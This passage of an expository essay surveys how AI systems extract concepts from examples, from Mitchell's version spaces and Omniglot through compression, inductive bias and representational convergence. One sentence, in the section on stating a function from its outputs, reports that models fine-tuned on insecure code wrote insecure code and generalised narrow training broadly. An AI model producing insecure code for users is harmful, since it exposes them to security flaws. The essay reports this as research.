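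The difficulty of the task depends on the form of the rule as well as the evidence. In *Selection Strategies in Cooperative Group Concept Attainment*, McGlynn gave groups a version of the task and found that "and" rules were the easiest on all five measures of performance. Exclusive "or" rules, which accept a card with one feature or the other but not both, were the hardest. Groups also used the focusing strategy less for "or" rules.

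In the 1970s, Tom Mitchell, whose definition of learning underlies much of machine learning, developed a procedure for finding a rule from examples. His version space is the set of rules that fit every example so far. Suppose objects are small or large, red or not, and metal or not. A rule that joins conditions with "and" can require either value of each attribute or ignore that attribute, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 such rules.

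| Example | In the concept? | Rules left | Narrowest rule left | Widest rule left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, red, metal | Yes | 8 | Small, red and metal | Any object |
| Small, red, non-metal | Yes | 4 | Small and red | Any object |
| Large, red, metal | No | 2 | Small and red | Small |
| Small, non-red, metal | No | 1 | Small and red | Small and red |

After the first example, a rule can either require the value that object has for each attribute or ignore the attribute, which leaves 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 rules. The second example belongs to the concept although it isn't metal, so it eliminates every rule that requires metal. That leaves "small and red", "small", "red" and "any object". The large red metal object is outside the concept, which eliminates "red" and "any object" because both would include it. The last example eliminates "small", leaving only "small and red".

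The program stores only the narrowest and widest rules that fit the examples. Every rule between them also fits, so it doesn't have to list them all. It can classify some objects before it has finished learning. When "small and red" and "small" are both left, it can already reject any large object, because both rules exclude it. The two rules give different answers for small objects that are not red, so it is useful to ask about one of those next. The final rule classifies all eight possible objects, whereas a table of the examples would cover only four.

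The method works only if the concept is an "and" rule, and the examples cannot prove that it is. If the concept were "red or metal", a few correct examples could eliminate every candidate rule. A single mislabeled example can also permanently eliminate the right rule.

### Winston's arch

A list of properties cannot describe an arch, because three bricks make an arch only if they are in the right relations to one another. Winston's 1970 MIT report, *Learning Structural Descriptions from Examples*, described programs that learned such concepts from scenes of toy blocks.

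The program starts with an arch and describes it as two upright bricks that support a third. The teacher then pushes the uprights together and tells the program that the result is not an arch. The program compares the two descriptions, finds that the uprights now touch, and adds the condition that they must not. If the teacher lays the top brick on the ground, the program learns by the same comparison that the uprights must support it. When the teacher puts a wedge on top and says that this is still an arch, the program widens "brick" to a class that includes both shapes.

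Winston called the failed arches near misses. Each differs from a real arch in one important way, so the program can identify which difference matters. Murdock (1997) summarizes the work as showing that a carefully selected set of positive and negative examples is enough for effective learning. The careful selection is also a weakness, because the program relies heavily on the teacher to choose the right examples. The program learned "arch" without being given a definition, but it built the concept from relations such as "touches" and "supports", which the programmer had supplied.

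In *Progress Report on Artificial Intelligence*, Minsky and Papert (1971) defended the idea of learning by building descriptions. They complained that psychologists had written a great deal about gradual learning through repetition and reward, and very little about learning from a single experience. Their example was a child who is told once that elephants in Brazil have two trunks, and who may object indignantly a year later.

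### Concepts without rules

Many everyday concepts are hard to capture with any rule, such as one that every chair meets and every stool fails. In the 1970s, the psychologist Eleanor Rosch found that people consider a robin a better example of a bird than a penguin, which is puzzling if a bird is anything that satisfies a rule. On the prototype account, people compare a new case with a typical one, and membership can be a matter of degree.

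A prototypical network is a neural network that works this way. It converts each image into a list of numbers, treats the list as a point in space, and averages the points for each class. It then assigns a new image to the class whose average is nearest. If the network has only one example of a class, the average is just that example, and accuracy depends on how well the network has learned to measure distance.

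A prototype is more useful for recognising things than for making them. Someone who knows the letter A can also write one, explain which strokes it consists of, and invent a new letter in the same style. The program account is meant to explain these abilities together.

### Characters as small programs

Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2015), in *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction*, tested this account on handwriting. They built a dataset called Omniglot, which contains pen strokes and finished images for 1,623 characters from 50 writing systems. Their model, Bayesian Program Learning (BPL), represents each character as a short program for drawing it. The program specifies the number of strokes, the smaller pen movements within each stroke, and where each stroke begins relative to earlier ones. Each run varies the drawing slightly at random.

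If ψ is the program, θ is one particular drawing made with it and I is the resulting image, the model scores a combination of all three as

P(ψ, θ, I) = P(ψ) × P(θ | ψ) × P(I | θ).

The first factor is how plausible the program is as a character, judged by experience with other alphabets. The second is how likely the program is to produce that particular drawing, including its wobbles. The third is how likely the drawing is to leave that pattern of ink. For several images of one character, BPL multiplies in the last two factors once for each image. Given an image of an unfamiliar character, BPL searches for the programs with the highest scores. It then recognises another example by checking how well those programs can redraw it.

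BPL first learned general facts about handwriting from 30 alphabets, including their pen strokes. In the main test, it was given one image of a character from a different alphabet and had to find the same character among 20 drawn by someone else. Guessing would be wrong 95% of the time. People were wrong 4.5% of the time, BPL 3.3%, and a neural network designed to compare pairs of images 8.0%.

In *The Omniglot challenge* (2019), Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum later gave the same test to a prototypical network. The ranges below are for two sets of five alphabets.

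| System | Errors after 30 alphabets | Errors after 5 alphabets |
|---|---|---|
| BPL | 3.3% | 4.0–4.3% |
| Standard image-recognition network | 13.5% | 22.3–24.0% |
| Prototypical network | 13.7% | 29.3–30.8% |

The other four tasks involved drawing. BPL had to produce new examples of a character, reproduce the way a person would draw it, invent a character to suit an unfamiliar alphabet, and invent one freely. Judges saw human and machine results side by side and tried to pick out the machine's, so 50% correct would mean they could not tell them apart. They scored 52% on new examples, 49% on characters for a given alphabet and 51% on free inventions. They did slightly better, at 59%, when they watched films of the drawing process.

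Lake and colleagues also removed parts of BPL to see which ones mattered. Allowing it only one stroke per character, so that it could no longer build characters out of parts, raised its recognition error rate from 3.3% to 14.0%. Disrupting what it had learned from other characters raised it to 11.0%.

These results are good evidence that a program can be a richer concept than a prototype, at least for handwriting. They are weaker evidence about concepts in general, because the designers had built in the knowledge that characters are made of pen strokes, and most concepts have no such obvious method of construction. Lake and colleagues reply that people never learn from scratch either. *Abstracted Gaussian Prototypes for True One-Shot Concept Learning* (2024) takes the stricter view that a one-shot learner should start as a blank slate, with no other data, and proposes a prototype-based system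 that recognises and generates characters under that restriction.

In *Towards a universal language of concepts*, a survey completed in 2022, Parab (2026) argues that programs could represent concepts of every kind. A named program can be used inside other programs, as "addition" is in arithmetic. It can also be revised, as when a pupil who can add whole numbers learns to add fractions. But some concepts, such as "left", "right", "up" and "down", make sense only together, so a separate program for each would not fully capture them. Parab also leaves open which basic operations a learner must begin with, the same difficulty that arose with Winston's "touches" and "supports".

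### Omniglot since 2015

Recognition improved quickly, partly because researchers made the test easier. Many tested their systems on characters from different alphabets, which are easier to tell apart than characters from the same one, and enlarged the training set by counting rotated characters as new. By 2019 one network trained on such an enlarged set had reached an error rate of 1.5% within alphabets, but no new system had attempted all five tasks. *Abstracted Gaussian Prototypes* describes deep learning as close to optimal at one-shot recognition by 2024.

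AI drawing has improved too. *Diffusion Models as Artists* (2023) compared people with diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, and found that people rely on fewer and more localised features when they draw from a single example. A model may therefore draw convincingly while grouping cases differently from people. The right grouping can also be unclear. *Latent Representation Matters* (2024) points out that, in a set of quick sketches, people asked to draw a "phone" might draw a smartphone or one with a rotary dial, so one word covers several visual concepts.

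*Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026) tested whether general-purpose models that handle both images and text could tell if two images showed the same character after a transformation. The study used one example of each of the 1,623 characters and describes this ability as fragile.

### A pattern that the network can use

On the fourth account, the concept in networks like these is a pattern in their activity. The networks store no explicit rule or drawing program, but researchers have ways of looking for such patterns. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied sums whose answers are all one too high, such as 1 + 1 = 3 and 2 + 2 = 5. Given eight examples, the best models, including the fairly small Llama-3 8B, continued the series almost perfectly. The researchers chose test sums whose answers the models could not copy from the examples, so the models had to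 work out "add one more".

A pattern inside a network is a concept only if the network can use it. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) gave models random walks through a set of states arranged, for instance, along a line, then required them to use that arrangement to solve a new task. Leading reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, often did much better than the open models in the study, but they did not solve the task completely.

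### Ng's definition and the copying machine

It would be convenient to have a definition that worked whichever account was correct. Ng (2025), in *On the Definition of Intelligence*, offers one: intelligence is the ability, given examples of a concept, to generate further examples of the same concept. The formal version uses these symbols:

- U is the set of everything that could be an example, including objects, images and actions.
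- K is the set of concepts, and Φ is a function that assigns each thing in U to a concept in K.
- C_k is everything that Φ assigns to the concept k. If k is "even number", C_k is all the even numbers.
- S is the collection of examples that the system receives, and Ŝ is the collection that it generates.
- F is a set of tests. Each test f gives any single thing a score between 0 and 1.
- σ combines the scores for a collection into one number, for example by averaging them.
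- ε is the largest difference that still counts as a match.

The gap between the two collections is then

Δ = sup over f in F of | σ({f(x) : x in S}) − σ({f(x′) : x′ in Ŝ}) |,

where "sup" means, in effect, the gap on whichever test separates them most. A system is ε-intelligent with respect to the concept if Δ is no larger than ε.

A system that only copies S passes perfectly, because its output Ŝ gets the same scores as S on every test. Δ is therefore zero for any concept, any tests and any way of combining the scores.

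A system that copies its examples can score better than one that has learned the concept. Suppose S is {2, 4, 8} and the concept is "even number". One system copies the three numbers and another produces {6, 10, 14}. If F contains only a test for even numbers, both systems get Δ = 0. But if F also includes a test for powers of two, every number in S passes it and none of {6, 10, 14} does. With σ as the average, the second system's Δ rises to 1, the worst possible value, while the copier's stays at 0.

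Someone applying the definition can leave out the test for powers of two only if they already know which concept is meant. Ng's own example has the same problem. A system that sees a horse and produces a car has given another example of "conveyances for human transport" only if no test checks for legs. A smaller difficulty is that Φ assigns each thing to one concept, although Ng says that things often belong to several, so a horse could not be both an animal and a conveyance without a second function.

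Ng might accept the copier. According to the paper, systems that rely on memorising can be intelligent, and so can a frozen model that cannot learn, because learning is a change in Δ over time. That position is consistent, but a definition that gives a photocopier full marks for every concept has trouble meeting Carnap's first requirement, similarity to ordinary use. One repair is to forbid copies and compare Ŝ with members of C_k that the system has not seen. Lake's judges did roughly this when they compared BPL's drawings with other people's drawings of the same character. A copier that adds a few specks of dust might still pass, so the repair also needs to specify how different a new example has to be.

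### Stating a function from its outputs

Another way to detect a system that only copies its examples is to ask it what the examples have in common. Treutlein and colleagues (2024) did this with language models in *Connecting the Dots*. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 (trained the finished model further) on the inputs and outputs of 19 simple functions, including adding 14, dividing by 3 and rounding down, and finding the remainder after division by 2. Each function had a meaningless six-letter name. Each training document gave the output for particular inputs between −99 and 98, but none gave the functions' definitions.

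A table of 3,762 stored answers could have handled the basic training task, since there were only 198 inputs for each function and each appeared about 13 times in training. But afterwards the researchers asked the model to write a function's definition in Python without giving it any examples. It correctly defined most of the simple functions, but often failed on those that combined multiplication and addition.

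To check that the model was not just producing likely-looking definitions, the researchers measured how often it gave one function's correct definition when asked about another function. It gave the correct definition much more often when asked about the function itself. It could also work backwards from an output to an input, which it had not been trained to do. Applying one function to the result of another was harder. After training with a different set of functions, the model beat the baseline by only 6% on this task.

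In another task, the model received only distances between known cities and a place labelled "City 50337". No single document identified the city, but together they implied that it was Paris. Across five such cities, the model named the right one 56% of the time, and it could also answer questions about the local food. It did less well when the researchers mixed two unnamed functions together. It identified the pair more often than chance but was still usually wrong.

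Putting up to 200 examples in the model's input worked less well than fine-tuning, but Treutlein and colleagues had picked tasks to show what fine-tuning could do, so the result may not hold for other tasks. Lampinen and Chaudhry (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, gave models the same information both ways and found that in-context learning could generalise more flexibly than fine-tuning.

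The original team reproduced one of its other tasks on Llama 3. Atticus Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, then reproduced the function and city tasks on Gemma 3 12B, an open model whose internal activity they could inspect. Fine-tuning all the model's layers almost entirely failed to produce the effect, but fine-tuning a single layer worked. The main effect of training that layer was to add one fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the model's activity. The model could also describe the function when the researchers trained such a vector directly and added it wherever the meaningless name appeared.

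Their explanation is that the model already represented the function or city, and that training linked the new name to it. This would make the result less impressive as concept extraction, because the model would be recognising a familiar concept under a new label. They reasonably call the hypothesis fuzzy, since repeated training runs produced quite different vectors, and none closely resembled the difference between the model's activity for the meaningless name and for the real one. The original study also found that models could learn functions such as "add 883", which is unlikely to be common in training data, although a model could still build it from two familiar ideas, addition and the number 883.

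Later work found that models could draw broad conclusions from narrow training. According to a review in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026), models trained on insecure code could report that their code was insecure, and a model trained to give 19th-century names for birds began acting as if it lived in the 19th century. The bird model had extracted a grouping from its examples and applied it widely, but it was probably not a grouping anyone would have wanted.

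### Originated and copied concepts

Bruner, Goodnow and Austin distinguished attaining a concept from forming one. Their participants already knew what red circles were and only had to discover that the experimenter had red circles in mind. If Atticus Wang and colleagues are right, the models in *Connecting the Dots* were in a similar position.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, an AI safety researcher, thinks the other ability is the one that matters. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a written debate with the researcher Abram Demski, Benson-Tilsen distinguishes ideas that a mind originates from ideas that it copies. A mind can originate an idea that others already have. On this view, children mostly originate their concept of a chair, learning to think about chairs largely by themselves and attaching the word "chair" later. Benson-Tilsen argues that language models and image generators do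 not get their concepts this way.

This is a demanding functional definition, because it depends on where a concept came from as well as what a system can do with it. It is also hard to apply. Children see adults sit on chairs that other adults have designed and arranged around tables, so even their concept of a chair comes partly from other people. A language model receives text full of human concepts but no instructions for representing them internally.

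Demski replied by citing *Connecting the Dots*, in which models stated definitions that their fine-tuning data only implied. If models can do this, they might eventually add to human knowledge whatever anyone could infer from it by induction, deduce the consequences, and repeat. Demski calls the result the inductive closure of human knowledge. Whether this answers Benson-Tilsen depends on whether the new conclusions would need concepts that the model did not already have.

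Benson-Tilsen once suggested a way to test whether a model can learn a new concept. Many models could probably infer the concept "red and smaller than a microwave" from two lists of objects, but this only combines familiar ideas. Angular momentum, the quantity whose conservation makes a skater spin faster when she pulls in her arms, was a new idea when physicists developed it. One could remove every trace of angular momentum from a model's training text but leave in ordinary momentum and rotation. If the model could then answer questions about angular momentum after a few examples and some time to think, Benson-Tilsen would be surprised and impressed. Byrnes's experiment with linear algebra is similar, except that his model would get textbooks to read.

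One reply was that a good reasoning model might well pass. Given several problems in which angular momentum is useful, it could detect that the same expression, r × p, recurs, and then use it in harder problems. (Here r is an object's position, p is its momentum, and × is the cross product, a way of multiplying two quantities that have directions.) Benson-Tilsen conceded that this would not be very surprising and called the original example confused.

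It was hard to decide what to remove. Many later ideas in physics depend on angular momentum, so they would presumably have to go as well. The cross product is a harder case, because leaving it in would give the model a head start. The model would need only to notice one useful combination, whereas physicists had worked out a great deal about angular momentum before anyone set out the cross product explicitly. Benson-Tilsen concluded that most concepts are similarly spread over many partial ideas and many years.

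Another critic doubted that new concepts were the right thing to look for, because creativity might consist mostly of combining existing ones. The best thinkers would then have better building blocks and search through them more efficiently. On that view, "red and smaller than a microwave" and angular momentum are both combinations of existing concepts, but they differ in how hard they are to find and how much they explain.

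Novelty alone is too easy a test. Benson-Tilsen pointed out that a short script could print endless definitions of the form "a space in which everything with property P also has property Q". Some of them would probably be both new and useful, but the script could not identify which ones. Benson-Tilsen later allowed that AI systems might originate some concepts in a limited way, and suggested that a different sign of the real ability would be a model producing new concepts about as good as a human scientist's, at about the same rate, in a field that needs them. That would be easier to observe than the origin of an idea, but it judges a system by its output, as a behavioural definition does.

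## What a learner must assume before data can teach it

A learner must assume something about which concepts are possible before it can extract one from data, although defining AI as concept extraction suggests that the concepts are already there. Mitchell's version-space procedure got from four labelled objects to the rule "small and red" because it considered only rules that join conditions with "and". Without that limit, the same four examples give no basis for classifying a new object.

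### Sixteen concepts that fit

Three yes-or-no features (small or large, red or not, metal or not) give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible objects. If any grouping of these objects can be a concept, there are 2^8 = 256 concepts to consider instead of 27, because each object is either in or out. The examples label four objects and leave four unlabelled, so 2^4 = 16 concepts still fit. A large red object that isn't metal belongs to eight of these 16, as does each of the other three unlabelled objects. Labelling another object halves the number of concepts left, but the remaining concepts still split evenly on every unlabelled object.

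In *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations* (1980), Mitchell concluded that a learner with no bias can only repeat the labels it has received. He used "bias" to mean any basis for choosing between generalisations other than their fit with the examples. The usual term is now "inductive bias", which doesn't imply prejudice or error. A bias can be a strict limit, such as considering only "and" rules, or a mild preference, such as trying short rules first. Winston's arch program was biased by the relations its programmer supplied, and BPL by its knowledge of pen strokes. Some definitions of intelligence, such as François Chollet's, take such biases into account.

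### No free lunch, ugly ducklings and grue

David Wolpert, a mathematician, extended this arithmetic to learning algorithms in the 1990s. If every possible way of labelling the cases is equally likely, all algorithms have the same expected error on cases outside their training data. In the example, a learner that chooses "small and red" answers "no" for all four unlabelled objects, while another learner could answer "yes" for all four. Averaged over the 16 concepts, each learner gets half its answers right. Such results are called no-free-lunch theorems.

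The no-free-lunch theorems, which people often cite as proof that no general-purpose learner can exist, assume that all labellings are equally likely. This is a strong assumption because almost all long labellings have no pattern. No method can shorten even one in a thousand strings of bits by more than 10 bits. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) points out that the theorems' practical relevance depends on how real problems are distributed and how well a learner's bias suits them. Wolpert's result rules out an algorithm that beats the others on average over all conceivable problems, but one algorithm can still be better on the problems people actually have.

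A learner could instead skip rules and put each new object with the labelled ones it most resembles. Satosi Watanabe's ugly duckling theorem, from 1969, shows why this also needs a bias. If every grouping counts as a property, every pair of different objects shares the same number of properties. Of the 256 groupings, 64 contain both the small red metal object and the small red non-metal one. The small red metal object and the large non-red non-metal one differ in every feature, yet they also appear together in 64. Resemblance therefore depends on treating some properties as more important than others. There may be excellent reasons for doing so, but they must come from something other than counting shared properties.

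The philosopher Nelson Goodman found a related problem in the words people use to describe evidence. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), he invented the word "grue". A thing is grue if someone examines it before a cut-off date, say 2100, and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" therefore fit the evidence equally well, but the second implies that emeralds miners first dig up in 2100 will be blue.

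"Grue" looks contrived because its definition mentions a date. Goodman replied that this depends on which words a person starts with. Let "bleen" mean blue if examined before 2100 and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before 2100 and bleen otherwise", so "green" would look contrived to them. Goodman's argument shows that the logical form of a generalisation cannot settle whether people should extend it to new cases. He suggested favouring words that people have often used in past predictions.

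### Preferring the simplest account

The main reply to all of this is to prefer the simplest account that fits the data. That requires a measure of simplicity, and the best known is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. A million digits that alternate between 0 and 1 have low complexity because a short program can print "01" half a million times, whereas the results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have no description much shorter than the full list.

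Ray Solomonoff, one of the participants at Dartmouth, turned this preference into a method of prediction, which he published in 1964. In a simplified form, Solomonoff induction gives every possible program a weight of 2^(−L), where L is its length in bits. It then discards the programs that conflict with the data and predicts what comes next by taking a weighted average of the remaining programs' predictions.

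Suppose "always green" takes 20 bits to write as a program, and "green until 2100, then blue" takes 30 because it has to include the date. Their weights are 2^(−20) and 2^(−30), a ratio of 1,024 to 1. If these were the only two programs, the chance that the first emerald of 2100 is green would be 1,024/1,025, or about 99.9%.

If a computer could simulate the process that produces the data, this method's expected total squared error over an endless series of predictions is finite, with a limit proportional to the length of the shortest program for that process. Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter use similar ideas to argue against the pessimistic reading of the no-free-lunch theorems in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011). A preference for simplicity is still a bias, but it works wherever the data have a pattern that a short program can capture. However, no computer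 can carry out the method in full, because no program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every object.

Jorma Rissanen's minimum description length principle, from 1978, is a related, practical method. It chooses the hypothesis H that minimizes L(H) + L(D | H), where L(H) is the number of bits needed to state the hypothesis and L(D | H) is the number needed to state the data given that hypothesis. Suppose two people have the same 1,000 emails and one wants to tell the other which are spam. Sending every label takes 1,000 bits. Sending a rule takes fewer bits, but the sender must also identify each email the rule mislabels, which takes about 10 bits per email (2^10 is 1,024, enough to number all of them).

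| Rule | Bits for the rule | Mistakes | Bits for corrections | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | – | 1,000 (all the labels) | 1,000 |
| Short | 10 | 20 | 200 | 210 |
| Medium | 60 | 8 | 80 | 140 |
| Long | 300 | 0 | 0 | 300 |

The medium rule is best in this invented example. The long rule makes no mistakes, but it uses 240 more bits than the medium rule to avoid eight, which suggests that it has memorised accidents. The principle also tolerates bad data better than the version-space procedure, since a single mislabelled example adds only about 10 bits to the total.

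### Understanding as compression

If the best account of some data is the one that gives the shortest description, it is tempting to define understanding as compression. Hutter has put money behind the idea. His contest asks people to compress a 1-gigabyte extract from Wikipedia, and its list of questions and answers, *Human Knowledge Compression Contest*, states that compression ratios "can be regarded as intelligence measures". The decompression program counts towards the total size, so nobody can hide the text inside it. According to the Hutter Prize's *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge*, the record is about 110 megabytes. (With Shane Legg, Hutter also proposed a measure of intelligence based on how well an agent achieves goals, which uses Kolmogorov complexity to weight its environments.)

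In 1998, José Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado proposed a stricter version, which requires an explanation that covers all the data without a list of exceptions. The shortest description may include such a list, as in the spam example. In the C-test, which is based on their work and resembles an IQ test, people continue series of letters such as a, d, g, j. Its designers calculate the difficulty of each series from the length of the program behind it and the time the program takes to run. They also avoid series with a rival continuation that is nearly as simple. Unlike Hutter's contest, which measures how small a particular file can get, the C-test measures how hard a pattern someone can find. *The anYnt Project Intelligence Test* (Insa-Cabrera, Hernandez-Orallo and colleagues, 2012) places the C-test among several attempts to define or test intelligence using these ideas.

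Language models have made the compression view more popular, because a good predictor is also a good compressor. If a model gives a text a probability of 1 in 1,024, a technique called arithmetic coding can store the text in 10 bits plus at most two more. *Know Your Limits* (2025) reports that methods based on transformers, the networks used in most language models, have compressed Wikipedia text to 0.85 bits per byte, compared with 2.58 for the common program gzip. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) found that Chinchilla 70B, trained mainly on text, compressed pieces of images to 43.4% of their size and recorded speech to 16.4%, while PNG and FLAC, which are designed for images and sound, compressed them to 58.5% and 30.3%. *Agentic System as Compressor* (2026) cites a comparison across models in which compression rose almost in line with ability on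 other tasks.

These figures leave out the size of the model. Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters take up 140 gigabytes at two bytes each, which is 140 times the size of the Wikipedia file in Hutter's contest. *Information Compression in the AI Era* (2024) reports that researchers disagree about whether to count the parameters. If they are counted, the model is a very poor way to compress one gigabyte of text, but otherwise a model could score very well by having memorised the file. Prequential coding avoids this problem because the sender and receiver start with identical untrained networks and update them in the same way after each passage, so nobody has to send the parameters. The total length then depends on how quickly the network learns, which makes this version closer to a definition of AI by learning.

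Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026), in *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression*, proved that anyone with an efficient next-token predictor can build an efficient compressor that loses at most two more bits per text on average. They also proved the reverse for compressors that preserve order, meaning that compressed texts stay in the same alphabetical order as the originals. The reverse fails for compressors in general if one-way functions exist, as most cryptographers believe. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

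Data can be easy to compress but hard to predict from left to right. Suppose each file contains a long string of digits that a cipher generated from a short key, followed by the key itself. A compressor can store just the key, because the receiver can regenerate the rest. For a model that has to predict the file from left to right, the digits look random until the key arrives. Someone who defines understanding as compression therefore has to decide whether a system that does well at only one of these tasks understands the data.

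The writer Ted Chiang raised a different objection in 2023, when he compared language models to a blurry JPEG of the web. In his view, compression explains why their output seems new but doesn't show that they understand anything. *Representation in large language models* (2025) replies that compression may be how the models form internal representations. Both could be partly right. A system may have to find real structure to save space, but a measure that counts every bit equally doesn't favor the structure people care about. In a photograph of a chair, for example, most of the bits describe the wood grain and the light, and very few depend on the object being a chair.

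### Which programming language?

The length of a program also depends on the language it is written in, or more formally on the reference machine that runs it. For any two general-purpose languages, the lengths differ by at most the length of a translator between them. This limit does not depend on the length of the data, so *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* follows the standard practice of choosing a reference machine arbitrarily.

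However, a fixed limit does not help much with small problems. A translator could take thousands of bits, whereas the labels for all eight objects in the three-feature example take eight bits. Kolmogorov complexity therefore gives no basis for choosing among the 16 remaining concepts until someone has chosen a language.

The choice of language also affects the emerald example. If "grue" and "bleen" are basic words, "always grue" might take 20 bits and "always green" 30, which would reverse the odds of 1,024 to 1. Examining a million more green emeralds before 2100 wouldn't change those odds, because the two programs make different predictions only for emeralds first examined in 2100 or later. Solomonoff's guarantee still holds, because a learner that favoured "grue" would soon correct itself after 2100. A preference for simplicity limits the long-run errors caused by a poor choice of language,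 but someone still has to choose the language.

### Will different learners find the same concepts?

John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, thinks some concepts are much better than others because of how the world is structured. He describes abstraction as summarising the information from one part of the world that is relevant far away. The exact position of each molecule in a tank of gas matters to the molecules next to it, but almost everything further away depends only on summaries such as temperature and pressure. Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is that most human concepts are summaries of this kind, and that a wide range of minds and machines will converge on roughly the same ones.

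Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a related result. Alice and Bob each have a model of two observations, X₁ and X₂. Their models make the same predictions, but they may explain them with different hidden variables, or latents. Each person's latent fully accounts for the connection between the observations. Alice can guarantee that hers is a function of Bob's, whatever latent Bob uses, exactly when it meets two conditions:

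- Mediation means that once someone knows the latent, X₁ provides no further information about X₂.
- Redundancy means that someone could work out the latent from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium meets both conditions for two well-separated parts of the gas. Either part is enough to determine the temperature, and once it is known, the details of one part give no information about the details of the other. Redundancy is necessary because Bob could use X₁ or X₂ itself as his latent, and Alice's latent must be recoverable from either. The result still holds approximately when the conditions hold only approximately.

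Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that some sets of observations have no natural latent. A more important limit here is that Alice and Bob must already make the same predictions. Someone who expects green emeralds in 2100 and someone who expects grue ones make different predictions. The theorem therefore helps explain how learners who already generalise alike could translate each other's concepts, but not why they would generalise alike.

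The way babies learn words is some evidence that people share a strong bias. Babies can learn a word from a handful of examples, so they must have mostly narrowed down its possible meanings before they heard it. Critics reply that which summaries are useful depends on the observer, a point made in both *Abstractions are not Natural* and an earlier post. For example, a tick senses gradients of heat, while a bat senses echoes. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) traces this example to the biologist Jakob von Uexküll.

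### Evidence from neural networks

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that as neural networks become more capable, they converge on a shared model of reality, whatever kind of data they learn from. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis. Their main test used 1,024 images from Wikipedia with their captions. A vision model converted each image into a list of numbers, and a language model did the same with each caption. For every item, the researchers found the ten others with the most similar lists in each model, then measured how much the two sets of ten overlapped. Two unrelated models would score about 0.01. The models they tested scored higher, and more capable language models matched vision models more closely.

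Some of the apparent convergence came from the size of the models. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) shuffled the items so that images no longer matched their captions, and found that larger models still got higher scores on many measures. After they corrected for this, the correlation between a language model's ability and its agreement with vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45 on one measure of the overall arrangement, but stayed at about 0.85 for nearest neighbours. They concluded that models converge on which items are close together.

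*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) found that some larger-scale structure converges too. The researchers linked all the items in each model's space into a single tree with the shortest possible total length, then checked which links appeared in both models' trees. In all 204 pairs of models, the trees shared significantly more links than expected by chance. But when the researchers also required the distances to match closely, the agreement score fell to about 6% of its original value.

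The agreement is also coarse. Koepke and colleagues found that one pair of models scored 0.135 with the original 1,024 items but 0.008 with a collection of 15 million. The nearest neighbour of a car may be the only other car in a small collection, but in a large one it may be a car in the same pose for the vision model and a caption about the same make for the language model. Higher scores were possible in large collections, where pairs of vision models or pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62. When the neighbourhood grew with the collection, to 1% of all items, vision and language models agreed about as much as before.

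Researchers have also disagreed about whether the trend continues in newer language models. Koepke and colleagues found that agreement levelled off when they measured ability with tests of knowledge and reasoning. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, attribute this to the captions. Across 21 language models, the correlation between general knowledge and agreement with a vision model was 0.46 with short, noisy Wikipedia captions and 0.66 with detailed captions written by people. Shortening the detailed captions to about a tenth of their length lowered it only to 0.59. Agreement did not correlate significantly with ability in mathematics. With good captions, agreement between a vision model and a language model was a little above 0.3, compared with about 0.5 between two models of the same kind. This is good evidence that the trend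 continues, but it comes from samples of 1,024 items, so it doesn't answer the objection about fine detail.

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but notes that nobody agrees on what the models are converging to. "Overwhelming" seems too strong for vision and language models, at least beyond broad categories. The cause of the agreement is also unclear, and *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (2026) describes two proposed explanations. One is that few internal arrangements can serve many tasks at once, which would support Wentworth. The other is that the usual training method favours simple structures, in which case networks may agree partly because they share an inductive bias. The networks also learn from photographs, captions and articles that people made, so they may be picking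 up human concepts from the choices those people made.

Even perfect agreement between two networks would not show what a concept refers to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) applies the disjunction problem, an old puzzle from the philosophy of mind. If a pattern of activity appears when a system sees a horse, and also when it sees a cow on a dark night, the pattern could mean "horse" and sometimes be wrong, or it could mean "horse or cow in the dark" and always be right. Finding the same pattern in a second network would not settle which meaning is correct.

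### Deutsch's objection

The physicist David Deutsch denies that people derive theories from data. He follows the philosopher Karl Popper, who once told a class to take pencil and paper, observe carefully and write down what they had observed, without saying what they were supposed to observe. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), Deutsch argues that people guess explanations and then criticise them, partly by experiment. Data help eliminate bad guesses but don't supply good ones. For example, nobody sees nuclear fusion in a point of light in the night sky, so someone had to guess that fusion powers the stars.

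In *Creative Blocks*, a 2012 essay on AI, Deutsch recalled seeing thousands of dates in years that began with "19", without exception, until the years began with "20". He wasn't surprised, and he expected the next "19" to be 17,000 years away, although nobody has ever experienced such a wait. He trusted his explanation of how calendars work over the pattern in his observations, however long it had held.

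The example is effective against a learner that just expects more of the same, but less so against one that prefers short descriptions, because a very short program can describe many dates by counting, and it predicts 2000 after 1999. Solomonoff induction resembles Popper's method in some ways, since it starts with every program as a guess and uses data only to eliminate those that fail.

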